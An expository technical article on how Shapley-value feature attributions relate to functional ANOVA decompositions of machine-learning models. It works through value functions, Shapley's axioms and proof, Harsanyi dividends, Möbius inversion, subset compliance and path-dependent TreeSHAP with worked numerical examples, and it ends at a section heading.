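# Shapley-value feature attributions and functional ANOVA decompositions of a trained model

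## Feature attributions, games and additive decompositions

A Shapley-value feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a share of it. The formula for the shares comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to work out what a player can expect from a cooperative game. A functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition comes from statistics. It writes the whole model as a sum of simpler functions, with one for each input on its own, one for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a function of all of them. The two methods are closely related. If the decomposition is chosen in the right way, splitting each of the simpler functions equally among the inputs it depends on gives the Shapley shares.

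Here, a trained model is a function f that takes d numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), called features, and returns one number, f(x). In a lender's model, the features might be an applicant's income, age and debts, and f(x) might be the predicted probability of default. The definitions are the same whether f is a regression equation, a collection of decision trees or a neural network, as long as we can compute f(x) for a given x.

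A feature attribution at x is a list of d numbers, φ_1(x) to φ_d(x), that sum to the prediction minus a reference value φ_0:

φ_1(x) + … + φ_d(x) = f(x) − φ_0

A common reference value is the model's average prediction, E[f(X)], over inputs X drawn at random from the population. The attributions then account for the difference between the prediction for this applicant and that average.

The sum does not determine the individual numbers, because anyone can choose the first d − 1 freely and let the last one make up the difference. For a linear model, f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd, a sensible choice is to give feature i its weight times its difference from the average, w_i·(x_i − E[X_i]). Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) recall in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the Shapley-based method of Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee yields exactly these numbers when the features are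 independent. Attribution becomes harder when features interact. If a model contains the term 2·x1·x2, no part of that term belongs to x1 alone, and a list of d numbers has no separate entry for the pair.

### The Shapley formula

A cooperative game consists of d players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of them. These subsets are called coalitions, and v(S) is what the members of S can obtain together. There are 2^d coalitions, including the empty set and the full set of players. When player i joins a coalition S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the player's marginal contribution to S. A player's marginal contribution usually varies between coalitions, so calculating a fair share requires a way to weight these contributions.

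Shapley's solution uses all of them. Let the players enter a room one at a time, credit each with the marginal contribution to the players already there, and average the credits over all d! possible orders of entry. Many orders lead to the same coalition S in front of player i, and grouping them gives the usual form of the Shapley value:

φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

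Here |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, because those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either of the others alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

In any single order, the credits add up to v(everybody) − v(nobody), because each step starts from the value where the previous one ended. The averages therefore add up to the same total, which is the property a feature attribution needs. Shapley also proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms, and this is the usual argument for using it.

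The formula applies to a model if we treat the features as players and use the model to define a value function v(x, S), which assigns a number to each subset S of features at the input x. For a fixed x, this function defines a cooperative game. The value of the full set of features is the prediction, v(x, all features) = f(x), and the value of the empty set is the reference value φ_0. Lundberg and Lee named the resulting family of methods SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017.

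### Absent features

The analogy is incomplete because two of three players can act without the third, but a function of three variables has no output when only two are given. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) describes the remedy as a switch. A feature in the coalition keeps its value from the target, which is the input under study, and a feature outside the coalition takes a reference value. For a target (t1, t2, t3) and a reference point (b1, b2, b3), the coalition of features 1 and 3 has the value f(t1, b2, t3).

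That settles the mechanics and leaves open where the reference values come from. Write x_S for the coordinates of x in S, and R for the remaining features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three rules as the most popular:

- Baseline: v(x, S) = f(x_S, b_R), with the absent features fixed at a reference point b.
- Marginal, also "interventional": v(x, S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], the average over the absent features' own joint distribution.
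- Conditional, also "observational" (or "conditional expectation"): v(x, S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average over the absent features given the kept ones.

Suppose the applicant is 22 and income is the absent feature. The baseline rule inserts one fixed income. The marginal rule averages the model's output over the incomes of the whole population, including those that hardly any 22-year-old has. The conditional rule averages only over the incomes of 22-year-olds.

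The term "interventional" comes from causal inference, where setting a variable by hand removes its dependence on the other variables. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) prefers "marginal" as less ambiguous, but that word also appears in "marginal contribution", which means the difference in value between two coalitions. Marginal contributions occur in every Shapley value, whichever of the three rules defines the game.

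The term "SHAP value" is also ambiguous. Bordt and von Luxburg cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper for the conditional rule, and add that KernelSHAP, that paper's popular algorithm, approximates the marginal one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites the same paper for the marginal rule. A SHAP value reported without its rule is therefore incompletely described. This matters because *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, rates the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice.

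### A model with two features

Two features are enough to compare these choices in numbers. Take

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2

and explain its prediction at the point (1, −0.7), where f = 1 − 0.7 − 1.4 = −1.1. The function and the point come from Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, who give both inputs mean 0 and variance 1 and set the correlation between them to 0.3. They use the example as a warning. Under the marginal rule, feature 1 receives an attribution of exactly zero at this point, although x1 plainly has an effect on the output.

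The comparison case is a correlation of 0. The marginal rule requires only the means, variances and correlation of the inputs. The conditional rule also requires the average of one input given the value of the other. To calculate this average, we assume that the inputs are jointly normal, which Hiabu and colleagues do not. The average of X2 given X1 = x1 is then the correlation times x1.

The baseline rule needs no distribution at all, which makes it the easiest place to see the Shapley formula at work. Put the reference point at (0, 0), the mean of the inputs. The empty coalition has the value f(0, 0) = 0, feature 1 alone has f(1, 0) = 1, feature 2 alone has f(0, −0.7) = −0.7, and both together have the prediction, −1.1. With two players there are two orders of entry:

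| Order of entry | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 | −2.1 |
| 2, then 1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | −1.4 |

The averages sum to −1.1, as required. Moving x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x2 is 0 but lowers it by 0.4 when x2 is −0.7, so feature 1's credit changes sign between the rows. Its attribution of 0.3 is the average of these two effects and does not show the sign change.

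### Functional decompositions

Statisticians handle joint effects by giving them terms of their own. A functional decomposition writes f as a sum with one term for every subset S of the features:

f(x) = Σ over all S of f_S(x_S)

The terms f_S are the decomposition's component functions. The component for the empty set is a constant. A component with a single feature, such as f_1(x1), is a main effect, and one with two or more, such as f_12(x1, x2), is an interaction. A model with ten features has 1,024 components, including 45 for pairs and 120 for triples, so a complete decomposition is readable only if most components are zero or close to it.

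The component f_1(x1) depends only on x1, but the attribution φ_1(x) can change with x2 even when x1 is fixed. In the two-feature model, with the baseline at zero and x2 = 0, feature 1 would receive 1 instead of 0.3. Hiabu and colleagues call an explanation global if each term depends only on the features it is about. By that definition, a functional decomposition is global and a Shapley attribution is local.

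Many decompositions fit the same f, because one can move any function of x1 from the main effect to the interaction without changing the sum. Reading the components off the model's formula, when there is one, does not solve the problem. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* considers f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 for independent inputs that are always positive. Raising x1 raises the output whatever the value of x2, and most people would call that an effect of x1, even though the formula contains only a product, which suggests an interaction without main effects.

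A decomposition therefore needs an identification constraint, which selects one set of components from all those that fit. Functional ANOVA is the classical case. For independent inputs, it requires every component except the constant to average to zero over each of its own variables.

### Origins and the equal-split formula

The statistical line is slightly older than the game-theoretic one. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, trace functional ANOVA to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Shapley's paper, *A value for n-person games* (republished online in 2009), followed in 1953. In 1963 John Harsanyi split the values of a game into "dividends", the amount that each coalition adds beyond the dividends of its smaller coalitions. In 2014 Art Owen used Shapley values to divide the variance of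 a model's output among its inputs; *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) finds related ideas in publications of 1980 and 1987 that do not mention Shapley. For single predictions, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, drew on coalitional games seven years before SHAP was named. Papers of 2022 and 2023 joined the two lines for single predictions: Hiabu and colleagues for the marginal rule, Herren and Hahn for the conditional rule, and Bordt and von Luxburg for any value function that meets a mild condition. Bordt and von Luxburg credit the central equation to Michel Grabisch, who gave it in 1997 for one game at a time. The terms in his equation are numbers, which the recent papers extend to functions of the features.

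That equation is the equal-split formula. Let f_S be the component functions of the decomposition that belongs to the chosen value function. Then the Shapley value of feature i at x is

φ_i(x) = Σ over all S that contain i of f_S(x_S) / |S|

A feature gets all of its main effect, half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. In the two-feature model with the baseline at zero, the components are the three terms of the formula for f, and at (1, −0.7) they equal 1, −0.7 and −1.4. Feature 1 gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and feature 2 gets −0.7 − 0.7 = −1.4, the same values we got by averaging over the orders of entry. Whether this agreement holds for every model and every input depends on which decomposition corresponds to which value function.

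## How Shapley derived his value, and the equal split inside the proof

Around 1950, game theory assumed that players can put a number on every prospect they might face. *A value for n-person games* points out that having to play a game is itself such a prospect, so the theory needs a way to evaluate games. Shapley wrote down three axioms and proved that only one rule satisfies them. The proof splits a sum of terms equally among the players. He obtained the formula that averages over orders of entry at the end, rather than starting from it.

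### The axioms

Game theorists set the value of the empty coalition to zero. A model's value function usually assigns the empty coalition a nonzero reference value φ_0, so we first subtract φ_0 from every v(S). Every marginal contribution stays the same, because it is the difference between the values of two coalitions.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists Shapley's three axioms as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. A coalition T is a "carrier" of the game if v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, so players outside T never make a difference. The efficiency axiom requires the values of the members of any carrier T to sum to v(T). Since the set of all players is always a carrier, the values of all players sum to the worth of the full set. The axiom also implies that any player j outside a carrier T has a value of zero, because T with j added is also a carrier and is worth the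 same.

Later authors usually separate the two requirements, which gives four axioms. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, state them as follows:

- Efficiency: φ_1 + … + φ_d = v(all players).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i = φ_j.
- Null player (or "dummy"): if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ_i = 0.
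- Additivity: for any two games v and w with the same players, φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w).

Shapley's own symmetry axiom requires that if the players exchange names, their values move with the names. This implies the version in the list, because exchanging two players who contribute equally to every coalition leaves the game unchanged.

Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms. Narahari (2012), in the lecture notes *The Shapley Value*, motivates a closely related axiom with a cricket match in which the toss matters. Let v be the game if the team wins the toss and w the game if it loses. The related axiom requires a player's expected payoff before the toss to be the probability-weighted average of the payoffs in v and w. For models, the natural case of additivity is a prediction that sums two other models' outputs. Critics dispute whether additivity is reasonable there, but the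 proof uses it only as a rule of arithmetic.

### Unanimity games

The proof begins with games so simple that the axioms alone determine each player's value. For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. With three players there are seven such games, one for each non-empty coalition. The game for {1, 2}, for example, assigns 1 to {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, and 0 to the other five.

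Any player outside T is a null player in u_T, because adding them to a coalition never changes its worth, and so gets 0. The members of T are interchangeable, because a coalition missing any one of them is worth 0. By symmetry they all get the same amount, and by efficiency these amounts sum to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. The same reasoning gives each member c/|T| in the game c·u_T, whether c is positive or negative.

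The next step is to show that every game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number. Call these numbers m(T), so that

v = Σ over all non-empty T of m(T) · u_T

For a particular coalition S, the only unanimity games that pay out are those whose T lies inside S. The equation therefore requires

v(S) = Σ over all non-empty T inside S of m(T)

We can solve these equations by working up from small coalitions. For a single player, m({i}) = v({i}). For a pair, the only unknown is m({i, j}), which must be v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). Each larger coalition also adds one equation and one unknown, so there is always exactly one solution. The unanimity games therefore form a basis of the space of all games, meaning that every game is a linear combination of them in exactly one way. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits this result to Shapley's 1953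 paper.

Additivity now finishes the argument. The value of a player in v is the sum of the player's values in the games m(T)·u_T, and we already know those:

φ_i(v) = Σ over all T that contain i of m(T) / |T|

No other rule can satisfy the axioms, and this one does. It is efficient because the members of each T divide all of m(T) among themselves, and the m(T) sum to the value of the full set. It is additive because adding two games adds their m(T). Two players who contribute equally to every coalition have matching terms, so they receive equal values. All the terms that involve a null player are zero, so that player receives zero.

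Shapley's 1953 theorem concerned superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as separately. A model's game need not be superadditive. In the two-feature model with the baseline at zero, the features are worth 1 and −0.7 separately but −1.1 together. The argument above never uses superadditivity, so it covers these games too if we apply the axioms to all games. A proof that stays within superadditive games has to deal with negative m(T) for a coalition of two or more, because m(T)·u_T is then not superadditive. It can do this by moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation. Both sides then contain only superadditive games, and additivity applies to each side. Dehez gives the decomposition behind this step, which writes any game as the difference between two games without negative coefficients.

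### Dividends and Möbius inversion

Shapley used the coefficients m(T) as a tool for the proof. In his work on bargaining, Harsanyi named them and interpreted m(T) as a dividend that the coalition T distributes to its members. Dehez dates the idea to 1959, although the usual citation is Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. The dividends of all the coalitions inside S add up to v(S), which is exactly what S can earn, so S can pay them. If a dividend is negative, the members share a loss. Dehez also credits Harsanyi with showing that dividing every dividend equally among the coalition's members gives each player the Shapley value.

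Working up from small coalitions is slow when S is large. Möbius inversion gives each dividend directly from the values of the game:

m(S) = Σ over all A inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |A|) · v(A)

The sign is plus for S itself, minus for coalitions with one fewer member, plus for those with two fewer, and so on. For a pair, the formula gives v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}), as before.

To see why it works in general, replace every v(A) on the right by the sum of the dividends inside A, and count how often a particular dividend m(T) turns up. It appears once for every coalition A that contains T and lies inside S. Suppose that S has k more members than T. The number of ways to choose an A with j of these extra members is the binomial coefficient C(k, j), and each such A has the sign (−1)^(k − j). The total coefficient of m(T) is therefore

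Σ from j = 0 to k of C(k, j) · (−1)^(k − j) = (1 − 1)^k

which is 0 whenever k is at least 1. If S has two members more than T, for example, the count is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Only k = 0 is left, where T is S itself and the coefficient is 1, so the alternating sum equals m(S).

All of this holds even if the players aren't people and v isn't money. Grabisch's 1997 work on set functions, for example, uses criteria for a decision in place of players. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) also calls the dividends the Möbius inverse, citing the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota.

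The dividends are unique, so if a game is already written as v(S) = Σ over T inside S of some numbers, those numbers are the dividends and no inversion is needed. Owen and Prieur give an example from statistics. Suppose that the inputs of a function are independent, and let the value of a set of inputs be the variance of the output that this set explains. Functional ANOVA already writes this explained variance as a sum of variance components, one for every subset of the set. These components are therefore the dividends, and splitting each one equally among its inputs gives the Shapley values. Owen had proved this in 2014, and with dividends the proof takes one line.

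### A three-player game

Krell, in *The Work*, an account of Shapley's main papers, describes how a RAND Corporation memorandum of 1951 worked towards the general value from three-player games. Three players are also the smallest number for which a dividend can belong to more than a pair. Take the game

v(1) = 2, v(2) = 1, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 5, v(13) = 2, v(23) = 1, v(123) = 8

where v(12) is short for v({1, 2}). Players 1 and 2 earn 3 separately and 5 together, so the dividend of their pair is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Player 3 adds nothing to either of them alone, and the dividends of {1, 3} and {2, 3} are zero. The dividend of all three is

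8 − 5 − 2 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 3

The next table splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition.

| Coalition | Value | Dividend | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | | | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
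| Total | | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 4, 3 and 1. The coalition {1, 3} has a value of 2 but a dividend of 0, because player 1 alone also has a value of 2. Player 3's Shapley value is above 0 only because the three players together produce 3 more than the sum of the smaller coalitions' dividends.

Averaging marginal contributions over the six orders of entry gives the same result:

| Order of entry | Credit to player 1 | Credit to player 2 | Credit to player 3 |
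|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 1 |

### Why the two formulas agree

The two tables agree for a reason that has nothing to do with these particular numbers. When player i joins a coalition A, the value rises from the sum of the dividends inside A to the sum of the dividends inside A ∪ {i}. The increase consists of the dividends of those coalitions that contain i and whose other members are all in A already:

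v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) = Σ over all T inside A of m(T ∪ {i})

Here T may be empty, in which case the term is i's own dividend.

So as the players enter one by one, each coalition's whole dividend goes to the last of its members to arrive. In the order 2, 1, 3, player 1 completes {1} and {1, 2} and gets 2 + 2 = 4. Player 3 then completes {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} and gets 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 3.

If all d! orders are equally likely, each member of S is equally likely to be the last member of S to arrive. A player i in S therefore collects the dividend m(S) with probability 1/|S| and gets m(S)/|S| from it on average. Summing over the coalitions that contain i gives the dividend formula, which completes the proof. The second table shows the frequencies for player 1, who arrives after player 2 in three of the six orders and last of all in two. Player 1's average payoff is 2 + (3/6)·2 + (2/6)·3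 = 4.

Shapley's proof runs in the opposite direction and uses algebra. It starts from the equal split, Σ m(S)/|S|, and replaces every m(S) by its alternating sum of values. Consider a coalition A that contains i and has a members. Its value v(A) enters the dividend of A itself and of every larger coalition, with alternating signs, and each dividend is divided by the size of its coalition. There are C(d − a, k) coalitions with k members more than A, so the total weight on v(A) is

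Σ from k = 0 to d − a of (−1)^k · C(d − a, k) / (a + k)

Writing 1/(a + k) as the integral of t^(a + k − 1) from 0 to 1 turns the sum into the integral of t^(a − 1)·(1 − t)^(d − a) over the same range, which equals (a − 1)!·(d − a)!/d!. The coalition A without i has the same weight with a minus sign, so the values pair up into marginal contributions, v(A) − v(A without i), with the weights of the usual Shapley formula.

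The marginal-contribution formula is thus a rearrangement of the equal split. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) starts from marginal contributions instead, describing the value as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". To reproduce the Shapley weights, we have to first draw a size from 0 to d − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then draw a coalition of that size at random from the other players.

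Shapley attributions can be read as shares of a model's additive terms, with each term divided equally among its variables. Shapley used this equal division in his 1953 proof and derived the formula about marginal contributions from it, so the division is not a modern reinterpretation of the formula.

### Where the equality comes from

The symmetry axiom makes the shares equal. Without it, a rule can divide each dividend in any proportions and still be efficient, be additive (provided the proportions do not depend on the game) and give null players nothing. According to Dehez, Shapley considered unequal treatment of symmetric players in 1953, with weights that come from outside the game. If player 1 in the three-player game has twice the weight of each of the others, player 1 receives two thirds of the dividend of {1, 2} and half of the dividend of all three. The values become about 4.83,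 2.42 and 0.75, which still sum to 8.

The dividends fix how much each group has to share, but not how its members split it. Vasil'ev studied the set of all payoffs that such splits can produce in Russian papers of 1975 and 1978, and Hammer, Peled and Sorensen did so independently in 1977. In the example, player 1 can receive anything from 2 to 7 and player 3 anything from 0 to 3.

Equal shares do not guarantee efficiency either. The Banzhaf value, a rule from the study of voting power, averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. A coalition drawn at random with these weights contains each other player with probability 1/2. It therefore contains all the other members of player i's group S with probability 1/2^(|S| − 1), which is player i's share of the dividend of S. Each member of a pair gets half the dividend, as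 with the Shapley value, but each member of a group of three gets only a quarter, leaving a quarter unassigned. The Banzhaf values in the example are 3.75, 2.75 and 0.75, which sum to 7.25 instead of 8. A feature attribution built on Banzhaf values would not account for the whole prediction.

Additivity raises a different difficulty for a single prediction, because the axiom compares values across games and an explanation at the input x involves only one game, v. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply the axioms to the subgames of v and to the sums and differences of those subgames, so games unrelated to the model are not needed. The subgame for a coalition T ignores every player outside T, so its value at S is v(S ∩ T).

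Möbius inversion explains why so few games suffice. The subgame for T is the sum of the terms m(A)·u_A over all coalitions A inside T. Inverting this relation, as for numbers, gives each m(T)·u_T as an alternating sum of subgames. The proof has to apply additivity only to these terms, all of which come from v. In a model, the subgame for T is the same prediction game with the features outside T permanently absent.

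## When a value function defines a decomposition of the model

Shapley's proof concerns a single game, but a model has a separate game for each input, because v(x, S) changes with x. Each applicant in the lender's data therefore has a separate set of dividends. These sets decompose the model only if they are consistent across applicants.

At a fixed x, Möbius inversion always decomposes f(x) into dividends m(x, S), one for each subset S of the d features. Each dividend is an alternating sum of the values v(x, L) over the subsets L of S. We don't subtract the reference value beforehand, so the empty set has the dividend m(x, ∅) = v(x, ∅), and all 2^d dividends sum to v(x, all features) = f(x).

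That sum may not be a functional decomposition. A component function f_1(x1) returns the same number for every input with the same x1, but the dividend m(x, {1}) is defined for the whole input x and could vary with any of its coordinates. If two applicants have the same income but different dividends for income, no function of income alone can return both numbers.

### Subset compliance

Bordt and von Luxburg give the condition that excludes this. They call a value function subset-compliant for f if it meets two requirements:

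- v(x, all features) = f(x).
- v(x, S) depends only on the coordinates of x in S.

The same requirements appeared two years earlier under other names. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) defines a "subset function" by the second requirement, and a "subset extension" of f as a subset function that agrees with f when all features are present. It uses these definitions to describe how explanation methods remove features from a model, while Bordt and von Luxburg use the condition to obtain a decomposition.

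Their Theorem 4 states that the dividends of a subset-compliant value function are the component functions of a decomposition of f. With Möbius inversion, the proof takes a few lines. Every L in the alternating sum for m(x, S) lies inside S, so v(x, L) depends only on coordinates in S. The whole sum then depends only on x_S, and we may write it as f_S(x_S). At every x these functions sum to f(x), so together they decompose f. For a pair of features the sum is

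f_12(x1, x2) = v(x, {1, 2}) − v(x, {1}) − v(x, {2}) + v(x, ∅)

The first term can vary with x1 and x2, the next two can each vary with only one of them, and the last is constant, so the whole expression depends only on x1 and x2. Bordt and von Luxburg's proof is longer because it also covers a family of interaction scores (n-Shapley values), but they point out that at a fixed x the result is an application of Grabisch's work on set functions.

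The condition is also necessary. Suppose that every dividend is a component function, so that m(x, S) = f_S(x_S) for all x, and that these components sum to f. A coalition's value is the sum of the dividends inside it:

v(x, S) = Σ over all L inside S of f_L(x_L)

No term on the right uses a coordinate outside S, and for the full set of features the sum is f(x), so v meets both requirements. We can also use the sum to find where a noncompliant rule fails. Let S be a smallest coalition whose value depends on a coordinate outside S. The dividend of each proper subset of S depends only on the coordinates in that subset, so the outside coordinate must appear in the dividend of S.

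### From a decomposition back to a value function

We can also start from the other end. Let f(x) = Σ g_S(x_S) be any decomposition of f, whatever its origin, and give each coalition the sum of the components inside it:

v(x, S) = Σ over all L inside S of g_L(x_L)

This value function is subset-compliant, for the reason just given. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove (Theorem 7) that its dividends are the components we started with. They substitute the sum into the Möbius formula and show that every term except g_S cancels. The result also follows without calculation from the uniqueness of dividends. At a fixed x, the numbers g_L(x_L) sum to v(x, S) over all L ⊆ S, for every coalition S, and only the dividends of v have this property.

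For a given f, subset-compliant value functions and functional decompositions therefore correspond one to one. Taking the dividends of a value function gives its decomposition, and summing the components recovers the value function. In the two-feature model, summing the components x1, x2 and 2·x1·x2 recovers the game of the baseline rule with reference point (0, 0).

A model f has many possible decompositions and many possible value functions. With two features, we can choose the constant, g_1 and g_2 freely and define g_12 as the rest of f. We can also choose v(x, ∅), v(x, {1}) and v(x, {2}) freely, as long as each of the last two depends only on its own coordinate, because the condition fixes only the value of the full set. With d features, there are 2^d − 1 free choices in both cases.

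### The equal split for models

At each x, the components are the dividends, so for any subset-compliant value function the equal-split formula gives φ_i(x) as the sum of f_S(x_S)/|S| over all S that contain i. This is the n = 1 case of Bordt and von Luxburg's Theorem 6, which gives each component's weight in an n-Shapley value.

Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, prove the formula directly from the axioms. They use Shapley's own argument, with each unanimity game multiplied by the value of a component. They remark that the result holds for any decomposition of f, not just functional ANOVA.

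Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, seem to disagree. They derive the equal split for the marginal rule (which they call kernel SHAP) only for the functional ANOVA components of a model with independent inputs, and they see "no such simple solution" when the inputs are dependent. Gevaert and Saeys start with a decomposition and use it to define the value function. Hu and Wang start with the marginal value function, and a given decomposition of f usually corresponds to a different value function. The equal split still holds for dependent inputs if we apply it to the components that the marginal rule itself defines.

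When a decomposition does not match the chosen rule, Hu and Wang offer another way to compute the model's Shapley values from it. They compute the Shapley values of each component separately under that rule and add them up. This is valid for any decomposition if the rule meets two conditions. The value function of a sum of two models must be the sum of their value functions, and a feature that a model does not use must not affect that model's value function. The baseline and marginal rules meet both conditions, but the conditional rule violates the second because an unused feature can carry information about a used one.

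### Which rules comply

The baseline, marginal and conditional rules are all subset-compliant. The baseline rule takes the values of the absent features from a fixed point, the marginal rule from one distribution used for all inputs, and the conditional rule from a distribution that depends on x only through x_S. When all features are present, there are no values to fill in, so the value is f(x).

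Another way to remove features is to train a new model without them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classify 26 explanation methods by how they remove features. Several of these methods, including one that Štrumbelj and colleagues published in 2009, fit a separate model to each subset of features. Write h_S for the model trained on the features in S, and let v(x, S) = h_S(x_S), with the original f for the full set. A submodel that never receives x2 cannot depend on x2, so this rule meets the requirement that v(x, S) depend only on the features in S. With ten features, it requires 1,023 submodels besides f, including a constant for the empty set.

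The resulting components contain the submodels' errors as well as the structure of f. In the two-feature model with independent inputs of mean 0, the best prediction of f from x1 alone is x1. If a submodel trained on too little data learns 0.8·x1 instead, while the submodel for x2 and the constant are exact, the main effect of feature 1 is 0.8·x1. The interaction becomes 0.2·x1 + 2·x1·x2, because the components must still sum to f. At (1, −0.7) the components are 0.8, −0.7 and −1.2. The attributions are 0.2 and −1.3, where exact submodels would give 0.3 and −1.4. Both pairs sum to −1.1, so checking the total does not reveal the error.

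Some methods do not meet the requirement that v(x, all features) equal f(x). Covert and colleagues list one, LossSHAP, which distributes a prediction's loss (a measure of how far the prediction is from the true answer). Its dividends add up to the loss, and can form a decomposition of the loss as a function of x, with the true answer held fixed, rather than of f.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether income is above some threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. Many widely used models add up the outputs of hundreds of such trees. TreeSHAP is a family of algorithms that attribute these models' predictions to their features, and its original, "path-dependent" variant uses its own value function.

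*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) writes this value function, v(x, S), as a recursion that runs from the top of the tree to the leaves. At a node that splits on a feature in S, the recursion follows the branch that x takes. At a node that splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of the node's training rows that took it.

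The recursion uses a coordinate x_i only when i is in S. The weights come from the training rows and are the same for every x, so v(x, S) depends on x_S alone. If S contains all features, the recursion follows x to its leaf and returns the prediction. Adding trees preserves both properties, so path-dependent TreeSHAP is subset-compliant.

We can even write its components down. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) expresses the value function leaf by leaf, as the leaf's number ν times one factor for each feature on the path to it. For a feature j that is present, the factor a_j(x_j) is 1 if x_j satisfies all the path's conditions on j and 0 otherwise. For an absent feature, the factor p_j is the product of the branch shares at the nodes that ask about j. Möbius inversion turns this product into another product, and the leaf's contribution to the component f_S is

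ν · Π over j in S of (a_j(x_j) − p_j) · Π over j not in S of p_j

If a path never tests a feature, both of that feature's factors equal 1, so the path contributes zero for every S that contains the feature. An interaction can therefore be nonzero only if some path in some tree tests all of its features.

The shares p_j depend on where a split is in the tree, so the components depend on how the tree was built. Take two features that are each 0 or 1, and a model that returns 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training rows, 40 have both features equal to 1, 40 have both equal to 0, 10 have only feature 1 equal to 1, and 10 have only feature 2 equal to 1. Tree A splits on feature 1 first, and then on feature 2 only if feature 1 is 1. Tree B uses the opposite order. The two trees return the same output for every input.

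For the prediction at (1, 1), tree A gives a value of 0.8 when only feature 1 is present, because feature 1 leads to the second question, where 80% of the arriving rows have feature 2 equal to 1. When only feature 2 is present, the value is 0.5. The top question sends half the rows to a leaf with 0 and the other half to the second question, where feature 2 leads to the leaf with 1. In tree B the two values are swapped.

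| Value function | No feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Tree A's game uses the conditional average for feature 1 and the marginal average for feature 2, and tree B's game does the reverse. As a result, one tree attributes three times as much to feature 1 as to feature 2, and the other attributes three times as much to feature 2 as to feature 1, although the model and the data are symmetric in the two features.

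Filom and colleagues found such a reversal with two trees of nearly equal statistical quality, whose top-ranked features differed on a non-negligible part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that have the same four leaves but give the same feature attributions of opposite sign. More training data does not help, because in general the path-dependent game approaches neither the marginal nor the conditional game. The problem disappears if the features are independent, because all three games then agree apart from sampling error.

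Both trees' components are correct decompositions of the same f, which shows that subset compliance is a weak condition. It guarantees that a decomposition exists, but the decomposition may depend on how f is programmed.

### A reference point that moves with the input

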